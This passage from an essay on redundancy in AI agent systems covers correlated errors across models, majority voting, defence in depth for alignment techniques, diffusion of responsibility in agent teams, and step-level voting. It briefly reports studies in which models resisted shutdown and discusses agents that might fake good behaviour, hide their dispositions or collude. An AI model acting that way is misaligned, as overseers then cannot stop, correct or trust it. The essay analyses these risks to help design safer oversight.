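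A smaller group of failures came from a gap in the specification, which doesn't define which of two methods a program should use to measure an angle. The methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but under the specification's rounding rule they give different results when an angle is very close to the limit. Some programs by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used a different method from the reference program and so counted as failing.

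Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs and took a majority vote within each group. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups, and the share with no failures rose from 56 percent to 68 percent. But the worst groups still failed 419 times.

The published figures fit a simple pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs. A random group of three contains at least two of those 18 programs about 31 percent of the time, and then it fails on all 419. This gives an average of 0.31 × 419, or about 131, which is almost exactly what the researchers found. Splitting the failures accordingly gives:

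| Source of failures | Average per single program | Average per voting group |
|---|---|---|
| The 419 shared inputs | about 157 | about 131 |
| Everything else | about 230 | almost none |
| Total | 387 | 131 |

Voting removed two-thirds of the failures in the bottom row, but only about a sixth in the top row. Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence yet that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. Most of the improvement came from outvoting individual bad programs, one of which caused more than half of all the failures. None of the 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the screening failed, so a single one of them would have done better than an average group of three. But nobody could have been sure of that in advance, and voting gives some protection against a bad choice.

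### Programs for 224 problems

One specification from the 1980s may not be typical. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems, using five languages and three styles of prompt. They left out problems that almost every model or almost no model could solve.

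Voting raised average reliability from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. The researchers calculated how much voting would have raised reliability if the same programs had failed independently. Groups of three achieved 43% of that gain and groups of five achieved 44%, which implies that five independent programs would have reached a reliability of roughly 0.95.

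When all the programs came from one model, the figures fell to 0.27 for three and 0.24 for five. However, these groups were more reliable than the mixed ones, at 0.92 and 0.94, probably because strong models wrote more of the programs that passed the initial screening and so made up more of the single-model groups. A group of programs from one strong model can therefore be more reliable than a mixed group that includes weak models, even though it gains less from voting.

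Other ways of adding variety helped little. Groups that mixed programming languages achieved 0.44 of the possible gain, compared with 0.37 for groups that used a single language. Mixing prompts made almost no difference, even though one prompt asked for unconventional solutions.

Failures also overlapped more on boundary cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. They overlapped significantly in 72 percent of program pairs on boundary cases, compared with 66 percent on ordinary inputs. Extra versions are therefore likely to help the file store least with its most harmful mistakes, which involve unusual items such as shortcuts.

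### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Language models answering questions also make the same mistakes more often than they would by chance. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions and measured how often two models that were both wrong had chosen the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choice among the three wrong options. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

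Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 have no publicly known connection, but they gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

Some of the agreement beyond what random choice would produce comes from the questions rather than from anything the models share, because a good multiple-choice question includes wrong answers that tempt people too. A majority vote can still fail, since a tempting wrong answer can mislead most of the models whatever the reason it is tempting.

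Nogueira and colleagues found that the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models, which seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding. But the two studies used different models, and Nogueira and colleagues looked at whether programs failed the same tests, whereas Kim and colleagues looked at whether wrong answers matched. It is still unclear whether models will fail together more or less as they improve.

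### A floor that more models can't lower

Sometimes every model is wrong, and then choosing among their answers can't help. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, treats the rate at which this happens as a limit on any group's accuracy. If every model is wrong on 5 percent of questions, neither a vote nor a system that picks the best model for each question can be right more than 95 percent of the time. The limit doesn't apply to agents that work out a new answer together.

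Chen uses a common-shock model to show why this rate may never reach zero. On a fraction π (pi) of questions, something makes every model fail together. On the rest, each model errs independently with probability a. The probability that all m models are wrong is then

π + (1 − π)aᵐ.

As m grows, aᵐ shrinks towards zero but π doesn't change. As an illustration, let π be 0.02 and a be 0.1. A single model is wrong 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 11.8 percent of the time. The table compares larger groups with models that have the same error rate but fail independently:

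| Number of models | All wrong | All wrong if errors were independent | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.8% | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 0.16% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 0.002% | 2.8% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 0.0000004% | 2.1% |

A majority vote of five models makes less than a quarter as many mistakes as one model, but adding models beyond nine brings almost no further improvement. If the company's 100,000 files followed this pattern, all the models would be wrong about 2,000 of them, however many models the company used.

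Chen measured the actual rate of shared failure with 67 models from 21 providers, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to small open models. Every model failed on 17 (5.2 percent) of the 330 competition maths problems that all 67 attempted. All 18 models tested on hard programming problems failed on 5 of the 63. Because these counts are small, the true maths figure could plausibly be from 3 to 8 percent. A wrong answer key would also look like a shared failure. To reduce this risk for the programming problems, Chen kept only those with a published solution that passed the tests.

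The question format made a large difference to how often every model was wrong. On 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was always right. When Chen removed the answer options and put questions from the same set to 18 models, all of them were wrong on 10 out of 79. When there are only a few options, at least one model in a large group will probably guess the right one, which keeps the all-wrong rate near zero but doesn't help a majority vote. Keeping or deleting a file is a choice between two options, so the company could find that at least one model was right about each file even though the majority was wrong about many of them.

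### What pairwise correlation leaves out

Researchers more often report the average correlation between the errors of two models. This is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. In the illustration above, every model gets the same 2 percent of questions wrong, yet the average correlation is only about 0.15, which is low enough to look harmless.

Chen proves that pairwise correlations can't reveal this. The numbers in the proof correspond to two groups of three models, A, B and C, which each answer four questions:

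| Question | Wrong in one group | Wrong in the other group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both groups, each model gets two of the four questions wrong, and any two models are wrong together on exactly one, so the correlation between every pair is zero. The three models in the middle column are never all wrong on the same question, but those in the right column are all wrong on one. A majority vote gets three questions wrong in the middle column and one in the right column.

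The same problem appeared in the real data when Chen used the correlations between 67 models to predict how often all of them would fail on a maths problem. A standard statistical method predicted 2.1 percent, less than half the true rate, and using a separate correlation for every pair raised the prediction only to 2.3 percent. The method was accurate for pairs of models but became less accurate as the group grew. It assumes that difficulty varies smoothly, so a large enough group will always contain a model that succeeds. A developer can avoid this assumption by giving all the models the same test questions and counting the questions that every model gets wrong.

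### How good a majority can get

A majority can be wrong long before every model is. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, worked out the limit. They treat each model's judgement as a mixture of something all the models share and something of its own. In a large committee the individual parts cancel out, but the shared part remains. If each model is right with probability p and the correlation between their judgements is ρ (rho), the error rate of an infinitely large committee is

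Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ).

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a random draw from a standard bell curve falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. For models that are right 80 percent of the time, Φ⁻¹(0.8) is about 0.84, and the formula gives:

| Correlation between judgements | Error rate of an infinitely large committee |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4% |
| 0.3 | 6.2% |
| 0.6 | 13.9% |
| 0.9 | 18.8% |

Li and Hai then collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to accept claims, maths solutions, programs and answers to trick questions. Among the open models, those from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. This figure concerns the judgements behind the answers, so it is higher than a correlation that counts only right and wrong answers would be. At that level, adding an unlimited number of such models would reduce a 20 percent error rate only to about 14 percent. Correlations varied widely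 between pairs, and the corresponding limits ranged from 4 to 18 percent.

The typical correlation between runs of the same model was 1.00, and a vote among three runs barely reduced the losses from wrong decisions. So on these tasks, a model repeated most of its errors when it was run again.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derived the same limit and showed that it holds even when the answers are combined in the best possible way. In one of their examples, a group of GPT models with an average accuracy of about 81 percent got a medical question about transport within nerve cells wrong because nearly all of them made the same mistake. A group of models from four companies got it right, although its average accuracy was only 72 percent.

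That example shows what variety can do at its best, but the average benefit is smaller. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If their error rates on false claims are p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, this happens with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

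In one comparison, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. If each model accepts 20 percent of false claims, then by the formula the share that both accept should fall from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Cutting each model's error rate to 15 percent while keeping the higher correlation would lower that share further, to 6.8 percent. In the experiments, both models accepted 8.9 percent of false claims when they came from different families and 9.8 percent when they came from the same family. With another way of reading the models' judgements, pairs from different families did worse, at 8.9 percent against 8.4 percent for pairs from the same family.

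Designers who mix models for variety may have to include weaker ones. Chen tried all 455 groups of three from a set of 15 models, and on hard questions the majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member. When the models were about equally good, however, mixed groups beat repeated runs of the best model by nearly 3 points.

### Whether alignment techniques fail together

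Developers also use redundancy when they combine several methods of making an AI safe, a strategy called defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, start with ten methods that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten methods fail together once in ten billion times. If the methods always fail together, the figure is 10 percent. Between these extremes, the common-shock formula shows that even a small overlap in failures greatly increases the risk. If a situation that defeats all ten methods has a 1 percent chance of occurring, the overall risk is at least 1 percent, which is 100 million times the independent figure.

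Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques and seven conditions that might make them fail. Five of the techniques are:

- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's outputs, and training favours the outputs they prefer.
- **AI feedback:** another model does the rating, guided by written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
- **Debate:** two models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.
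- **Representation engineering:** researchers find the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and adjust them.

In their assessment, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have the same weaknesses, so they share a column:

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback, weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept a high safety tax | Holds | Holds | Unclear | Holds |
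| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | May fail | May fail | Holds | May fail |
| Models collude | Holds | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes wider misbehaviour | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| Checking work is hardly easier than doing it | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
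| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are cheap and fit easily into how companies already build models. But they share five of the seven weaknesses, so combining them adds less protection than combining three independent techniques would. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because only the last weakness clearly threatens both. Scientist AI is the only one of the seven techniques that avoids that weakness. It is a proposal to build systems that explain and predict but don't pursue goals, and Dung and Mai expect such systems to be considerably less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future.

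These entries are judgements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. "May fail" means the chance of failure is too large to ignore, so two techniques with the same weakness won't necessarily fail at the same time. Debate and representation engineering also may not work together in one system. But the comparison supports a practical rule in the paper, that a technique with unusual weaknesses can be worth more than a somewhat more reliable one that fails when the others do.

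### What a vote can catch

Whether voting helps the file-store agent depends on whether its mistake comes from a chance slip, a shared misunderstanding or a shared disposition.

A vote among agents catches most random errors, such as misreading one filename, even when the agents are copies of a single model. But Li and Hai's results suggest that random errors may be only a small part of the problem, at least for yes-or-no judgements.

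Agents that share a misunderstanding are trying to do the right thing but have the same wrong idea, as the coding agents did about circles. Besides mixing models, the company could give the agents different sources of information. For example, one agent could see only file names, while another checks where each file is stored. Asking the agents whether their answers are consistent may not expose the problem. Gorbett and colleagues point out that two models which both accept "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and reject the reverse are consistent and agree with each other, so they look the same as two models that are right.

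Agents have a shared disposition when they all tend to act in a way the operators don't want, even when they understand the situation. If all three file-store agents put finishing the job ahead of a request to stop, they will all vote to carry on. Using models from different companies may not help much. In the experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, the three models that each resisted shutdown in at least 88 percent of runs came from two companies. Even if those models had chosen independently, a majority would have kept working at least 96 percent of the time.

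Agents that share a disposition may also hide it or collude, which agents that only share a misunderstanding have no reason to do. The studies of programs and questions can't measure this risk, because they test whether models can find the right answer, not whether they would act on it. To measure it, a developer would need tests in which the agents know what the operators want and have a reason to do something else. Adding copies of the same agent doesn't change its disposition. Drexler proposed rewarding a critic for finding faults, which at least gives it a different incentive from the agent it checks. But the critic is still a trained model, and Dung and Mai found that nearly all the techniques they compared share the weakness that good behaviour in training may not carry over to new situations.

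## How adding checkers can make a system less safe

The programs and models in those studies worked separately, so adding another one couldn't make the rest careless. Checkers who know about each other may behave differently. Experts had urged the US Congress to protect nuclear sites from terrorists by posting more guards. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could make the sites less secure. Extra parts bring faults of their own, people check less carefully when others are checking too, and operators take more risks when they have a backup.

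### An extra engine can also explode

Sagan illustrates the first problem with aircraft engines. Another engine can keep a plane flying if the rest fail, but it is also one more engine that can catch fire and bring the plane down. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, gives a version with simple numbers. Each engine has a one in ten chance of failing during a flight, one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft, and the plane can fly on a single engine. With n engines, the chance of disaster is

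1 − 0.99ⁿ + 0.09ⁿ,

where 0.99 is the chance that an engine doesn't explode and 0.09 is the chance that it fails without exploding.

| Engines | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% |
| 2 | 2.8% |
| 3 | 3.0% |
| 4 | 3.9% |

Two engines are safest here, and Boeing came to the same conclusion about its 777 using very different probabilities.

Adding a guard, like adding an engine, can increase the risk, because the new guard might help the terrorists. An extra checker for the file store carries a similar risk if it has permission to repair other agents' mistakes, since it can then delete files itself. A checker that can only read files and report what it finds can't do that damage.

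### Leaving it to someone else

In The American Scholar's *On the Brink*, Sagan describes how the US Air Force mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber in August 2007 and flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana. The pilots thought the missiles were conventional. No one had double-checked, because everyone assumed someone else would. The plane sat on runways for more than 24 hours without the armed guards who normally protect nuclear weapons.

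Adding checkers still reduces missed errors unless each checker becomes much less careful. Suppose one careful checker misses 10 percent of errors. Two checkers who miss errors independently will together miss fewer than 10 percent as long as each misses less than 31.6 percent, because 0.316² is about 0.1. With eight checkers, each could miss almost 75 percent. These limits are lower if the checkers tend to miss the same errors.

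*Redundancy and Reliability* formally models people who each choose how hard to check, and finds that a larger team can be less reliable than a smaller one. If relaxing slightly saves people a lot of trouble, they relax only slightly when the team grows, and the team can stay as reliable as before. Otherwise they may relax so much that the extra members don't make up for it.

Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's three problems at a site that needs ten fully effective guards. Shirking alone didn't make security collapse, although it wasted effort. But the model's assumptions imply that adding a few guards does harm:

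| Guards | Effectiveness of each | Combined strength |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 10.0 |
| 12 | 0.70 | 8.4 |
| 15 | 0.60 | 9.0 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 11.0 |

The simulated administrators kept hiring until they had made up the loss, which took 18 guards. If they had stopped at 12, they would have been better off with 10. The recovery also depends on the assumption that effectiveness never falls much below 0.55. Adding guards did backfire when some guards worked for the terrorists, and shirking made this worse because it led the administrators to hire more.

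Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic study that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines under single-checking and 2.12 under double-checking, a reduction of 29 percent. The second nurse helped, but much less than a careful and independent checker should. According to *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a recorded double-check may be anything from an independent check to a joint confirmation in which one nurse primes the other.

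### The second O-ring

Sagan's main example of operators relying too much on a backup is the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces his account at length. Two O-rings sealed a critical joint in the Shuttle's solid rocket booster. If hot gas burned past the primary ring, the secondary ring was supposed to keep the joint sealed.

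The night before the launch was exceptionally cold, and engineers at Morton Thiokol warned that the primary ring might take too long to move into place. Four senior managers at the company supported a delay until a NASA official reminded them of the secondary ring. One manager later recalled asking what would happen if the engineers were right: "And the answer was, the secondary O-ring would seat". But the cold had made both rings less resilient. Hot gas escaped through the joint, broke into the external fuel tank and ignited the fuel.

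Many people instead blame the decision on political pressure to launch, an underlying theme of the official inquiry. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA's procedures had gradually made risky operations seem normal unless somebody could prove they were extremely unsafe. Sagan objects that officials did discuss the cold that night, following the existing safety rules, and that Vaughan doesn't explain why nobody insisted on more time. The managers' change of mind is good evidence for Sagan's view, but it doesn't rule out the other explanations. Managers under pressure to launch, for instance, would have welcomed a reason to stop worrying.

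The company with the file store could make a similar mistake. Suppose adding a second agent halves the rate of bad deletions, and the company then lets the pair handle three times as many files without human review. The number of bad deletions would rise by 50%.

### One agent against a team of nine

Sagan points out that engineers can usually ignore shirking because mechanical backups don't know about each other. The same is true of three copies of a language model that vote without being told about the others, but agents that work as a team do know about each other. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports that models judge less independently when they believe other agents are involved, even before any messages pass between them.

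Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, measured what happens when agents do real work together. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, which was fatal in the task if missed. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

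The agents had to choose between safety and cost because they could not meet both goals. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Treating even 27 patients costs $1,445 per patient on average, but the budget covers treatment for only 14. The researchers scored safety by the share of sepsis cases the program caught.

One experiment compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. The manager divided the work into eight parts, one for each coder, and the coders couldn't message each other. This team wasn't redundant in the usual sense, because the coders did different jobs. But any of the nine could have checked whether the finished program was safe, so each could leave that to the others.

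The researchers tried several changes to the team, with roughly 30 runs for each model and arrangement. The table shows how many more percentage points of sepsis cases each arrangement caught than the unmodified team:

| Model | Single agent | Group chat | Safety document | Safety lead | Document and lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 54.2 | 53.5 | 78.9 | 84.2 |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 15.9 | 15.8 | 23.1 | 29.0 |
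| Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | −2.8 | 7.3 | 37.6 | 36.1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 15.9 | 19.1 |
| Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 10.5 | −0.6 | 10.9 |

The safety lead was a coder whom the manager put in charge of the whole system's safety, with permission to change any file. The safety document was a specification that the manager wrote before dividing up the work and shared with all the coders. Only using both reliably brought the team back to the level of a single agent. The lead alone was next best, while the document alone gave smaller and less consistent gains. Group chat helped Mythos Preview a great deal but did not help Opus 4.6.

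Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably make a team as safe as one agent working alone, even when every coder had a dedicated reviewer. The researchers also tried having the coders review one another and having the manager review everything. They then repeated all three setups with instructions to test the safety of the whole system.

### Evidence that responsibility was diffused

To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed it was missing sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. The model also recorded when agents said someone else should fix a problem or argued that it didn't need fixing. It had to support each label with a quotation. The model had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels even though its instructions warned against this.

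Averaged over the five models, a single agent's catch rate was 24.1 percentage points higher than the team's. The researchers then compared runs in which agents had behaved alike. The gap fell to 18.4 points when the researchers controlled for whether anyone tested the program, to 16.8 when they added whether anyone noticed the harm, and to 3.9 when they added whether anyone tried to fix it. Together, the three behaviours accounted for 84 percent of the gap.

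They also accounted for 76 percent of the safety lead's benefit but only 6 percent of the document's. The document didn't get agents to test more. Srinivasan and colleagues think it made the coders more cautious within their own parts of the program, which would explain why the document works well with a safety lead.

These percentages don't prove that diffusion of responsibility caused the gap, because the researchers randomly assigned the team arrangements but only observed which runs included testing and fixing. Results from their second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation while attracting views, support this explanation less. A single agent beat the team by 12.4 points on average, but the same behaviours accounted for only 16 percent of that gap, which wasn't statistically significant. Adding a safety lead alone raised the team's score by 1.5 points, while adding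 a lead with a document raised it by 8.5.

The recommender results also show that a team's behaviour is hard to predict from one test. Mythos Preview had the largest gap of any model on the sepsis task but the smallest on the recommender, at about 3 points. In a third set of tests, teams wrote consulting proposals, and an independent ethics lead raised Opus 4.1's ethics scores above those of a single agent. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models might behave differently.

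### When the voter is the weak part

Redundancy can also fail because of the mechanisms that manage it. In the essay *When Redundancy Actually Helps*, Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, gives the rule that the complexity that redundancy adds must not reduce availability by more than the redundancy increases it.

For the file store, a majority vote among three computations cut the error rate from 0.01 to 0.000298, assuming independent errors and a voter that never fails. If the voter gives a wrong decision with probability v, the overall error rate is

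v + (1 − v) × 0.000298.

| How often the voter fails | Wrong decisions in 100,000 files |
|---|---|
| Never | 30 |
| 0.1% | 130 |
| 0.5% | 530 |
| 1% | 1,030 |
| No voter, one computation | 1,000 |

A voter that fails 1 percent of the time cancels the whole benefit of three good computations, and the company pays three times as much for a slightly worse result than a single computation would give. Adding more computations wouldn't help, because the system's error rate can't fall below the voter's. Downer notes that duplicating the voter leads to an infinite regress, since something then has to choose between the voters.

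When the three computations vote on whether to keep or delete a file, a few lines of ordinary code can count the votes almost perfectly. If they write plans instead, something has to decide whether the plans agree. A language model doing that job might make mistakes as often as the three computations do.

Brooker adds three more conditions. The system must be able to run with a part missing, tell reliably which parts are healthy, and return to full redundancy afterwards. The second is difficult because parts don't always fail as their designers expect. In 2005 a Boeing 777 suddenly pitched upwards after leaving Perth because an accelerometer had failed. The accelerometer had a backup, but the designers had assumed that a failed one would output zero volts. This one produced a high voltage, which the computer mishandled.

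### Giving each checker a duty

Having more than one checker is sometimes better. In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn replied to Sagan that a larger force can control the risk of a disloyal guard, because it has enough people that nobody is ever alone where one person could cause a catastrophe. Organisations that handle nuclear weapons routinely enforce this two-man rule. The extra guards help because each has a specific post and a specific person to watch.

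Downer describes a Lockheed L-1011 on which several engines failed because the same staff had serviced all three and left the O-rings out of every oil line. Airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft across wide oceans must now have different people do the same job on each engine.

The sepsis task compared shared responsibility with assigned responsibility. In one arrangement, the researchers told all eight coders that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem they saw, whoever had caused it. The group still did worse than a single agent. Giving the job to one named coder usually worked much better, even though seven fewer coders were looking for problems.

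However, a named lead is also a single point of failure, and a lead with permission to change any file can do more damage than an ordinary coder. The company could reduce this risk by giving two agents read-only access and different duties, so that neither could assume the other was doing its job. One would follow every shortcut to see where it leads, and the other would compare the planned deletions with the lawyers' list of files to keep.

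## Voting on every step compared with one agent thinking longer

Instead of paying for extra agents for the file store, the company could pay for one agent to think longer. Which option improves accuracy more depends partly on the length of the job, because the chance of at least one error grows with the number of steps. If an agent makes one error per thousand steps, it completes a thousand-step task without a mistake with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. For ten thousand steps, the probability is 0.005 percent. A single-pass planner cannot catch an error at a later step, so it is very unlikely to complete a long task that tolerates no errors.

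Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that this calculation treats every token a model writes as equally risky. They cite studies suggesting that only 5 to 10 percent of tokens depend on distant context, and argue that the serious errors happen there. If a thousand-token answer contains 100 of these key decisions, each wrong 1 percent of the time, and nothing else goes wrong, it succeeds 37 percent of the time. If the number of key decisions grows only with the square root of the length, an answer ten times as long has 316 of them and succeeds 4 percent of the time. The success rate would stop falling if the number of key decisions stopped growing.

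This model combines other people's results, and nobody has fitted it to any benchmark. It suits an essay built around a few claims better than it suits the file store, where every extra file adds another decision.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, kept errors down by voting on every step. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models that wrote out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves), but their success rate fell to zero with more.

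Meyerson and colleagues' system splits the task into single moves and calls a language model separately for each one. The model receives the rules, the previous move and the position of every disk, and returns the next move and the resulting position. Its context stays short because it receives nothing about the rest of the solution.

The system makes separate calls with the same question until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. In the full run k was 3, so if the first three answers matched, the system accepted that move. Christiano's agents lose thinking time to discussion, but these calls never communicate, so voting requires only extra calls.

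The system also discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asks again. Ordinary answers were wrong about 0.1 percent of the time, while those longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10 percent of the time. In one long answer, the model treated a disk underneath another as free to move. It found three legal moves instead of the one described in the instructions, and repeated the same reasoning until it reached a 2,048-token limit. Such answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but they tended to occur on the same moves. When the system accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than the one or two expected if errors were independent.

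The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Move 10,241 was the hardest and took 18 votes. The model sometimes read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end, and so moved disk 13 when it should have moved disk 2. Two versions of this mistake had the same wrong move but different resulting positions, so the system counted them as different answers and split the wrong votes between them. A few lines of ordinary code that checked the puzzle's rules would have rejected both.

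### How often the vote is right

Suppose each vote goes to the right answer with probability p and otherwise to one particular wrong answer. This is the worst case, because the wrong votes can't split. Let R be a right vote and W a wrong one, and take k = 3. The right answer could win with the sequence RWRRR, which has probability p⁴(1 − p). Swapping every vote gives WRWWW, which makes the wrong answer win and has probability (1 − p)⁴p. The first sequence is therefore p³/(1 − p)³ times as likely as the second.

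Every sequence in which the right answer wins has a mirror image like this. The winner always has exactly k more votes than the loser, so the ratio is always pᵏ/(1 − p)ᵏ. The right answer therefore wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

Raising this to the power of the number of steps gives the chance of completing the whole task. For the 20-disk puzzle with p = 0.99, the results are:

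| Lead required (k) | Chance that a move is wrong | Chance of no errors in the whole task | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | almost 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | almost 0 | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.06 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.08 |

The model in the real run was more accurate than this, so k = 3 was enough.

This rule is more efficient than a fixed majority. For the 100,000 files, at the same 1 percent error rate, requiring a lead of three would reduce the number of mistakes from about 30 with a three-way majority to 0.1 on average. It would take an average of 3.06 votes per file instead of 3, because only the 3 percent of files on which the first three votes disagree need extra votes.

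These figures assume that errors are independent. Meyerson and colleagues checked for shared errors by running 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice, and found no move that was wrong both times. But at roughly one error per thousand moves, each run would have contained only about ten errors, so the check could have missed a moderate correlation.

### What the votes cost

If each vote has a 99 percent chance of being correct (p = 0.99), each extra vote in the required lead makes errors about 99 times rarer, so the task can be about 99 times as long for the same chance of success. For a 95 percent chance of finishing without an error, a thousand steps need a lead of three, a million need four and a billion need six. A lead of three or four takes about three or four times as much computation as a single pass, which is similar to the worst-case increase in computing time from making a contract algorithm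 interruptible at any time. The lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so total computation grows in proportion to s ln s. The votes on one step can run simultaneously, so the waiting time grows only in proportion to s.

Voting on larger pieces costs much more because whole sequences of moves have to match. If each call made 100 moves, only about 37 percent of calls would produce a usable vote, making the cost about 2.7 times as high. With 1,000 moves per call, the cost would be about 23,000 times as high.

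The 20-disk run needed at least three calls for each move, for a total of more than 3.1 million. The shortest answer in the first round of voting was 256 tokens long, so the run probably generated over 800 million tokens. Meyerson and colleagues first estimated each model's error rate and price on a sample of moves, then chose OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without built-in reasoning. They estimated that this saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models. The more expensive reasoning models would have cost more even if they had never made a mistake, because the task takes a million calls.

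### What the puzzle supplied in advance

A short conventional program can solve the puzzle for almost nothing. Meyerson and colleagues accept this, since they wanted to test whether language models can carry out long instructions reliably. The task gave them several things:

- **The steps.** Every move is a separate step, and nobody had to work out how to divide the task.
- **A strategy for each step.** The prompt said to move the smallest disk clockwise on every other move, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it alone.
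- **A complete record of the situation.** The positions of 20 disks and the previous move are all that anyone needs to continue.
- **One right answer per step.** A program can compare two answers exactly, and the researchers could measure the error rate before paying for the full run.

Deleting duplicates nearly meets these conditions, because each file is a step and the answer is either keep or delete. But the right answer may depend on other files, and the company can't measure the error rate until someone checks a sample by hand. Reorganising the store has no single right answer. Research and software repair often lack even a list of steps, because the next step depends on what the last one revealed.

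Meyerson and colleagues also tried having agents work out the steps. Some agents proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems, and others voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system got every product of two five-digit numbers right and 95 percent of the products of two six-digit numbers. Multiplication still has one right answer, so this experiment relaxes only the first two conditions.

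They suggest that splitting work this way could make AI safer, because agents with narrow jobs are easier to audit and have less chance to collude. But Yudkowsky's point that good parts can add up to a bad whole applies here. If the strategy in the prompt were wrong, voting would make the system carry it out more reliably.

### Why one agent could do at least as well

The Hanoi result seems to conflict with two theorems. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, start from the fact that agents in a team work from each other's messages. A single agent with all the original information could write the same messages to itself and then make the same decision, so its best possible performance is at least as good as the team's. If Y is the right answer, C is everything the single agent has and M is the messages derived from C, then

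I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C),

where I measures how much information one thing gives about another. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, proved a similar result for any network of agents that gets no new information from outside. It can't beat an ideal decision maker who sees the same evidence.

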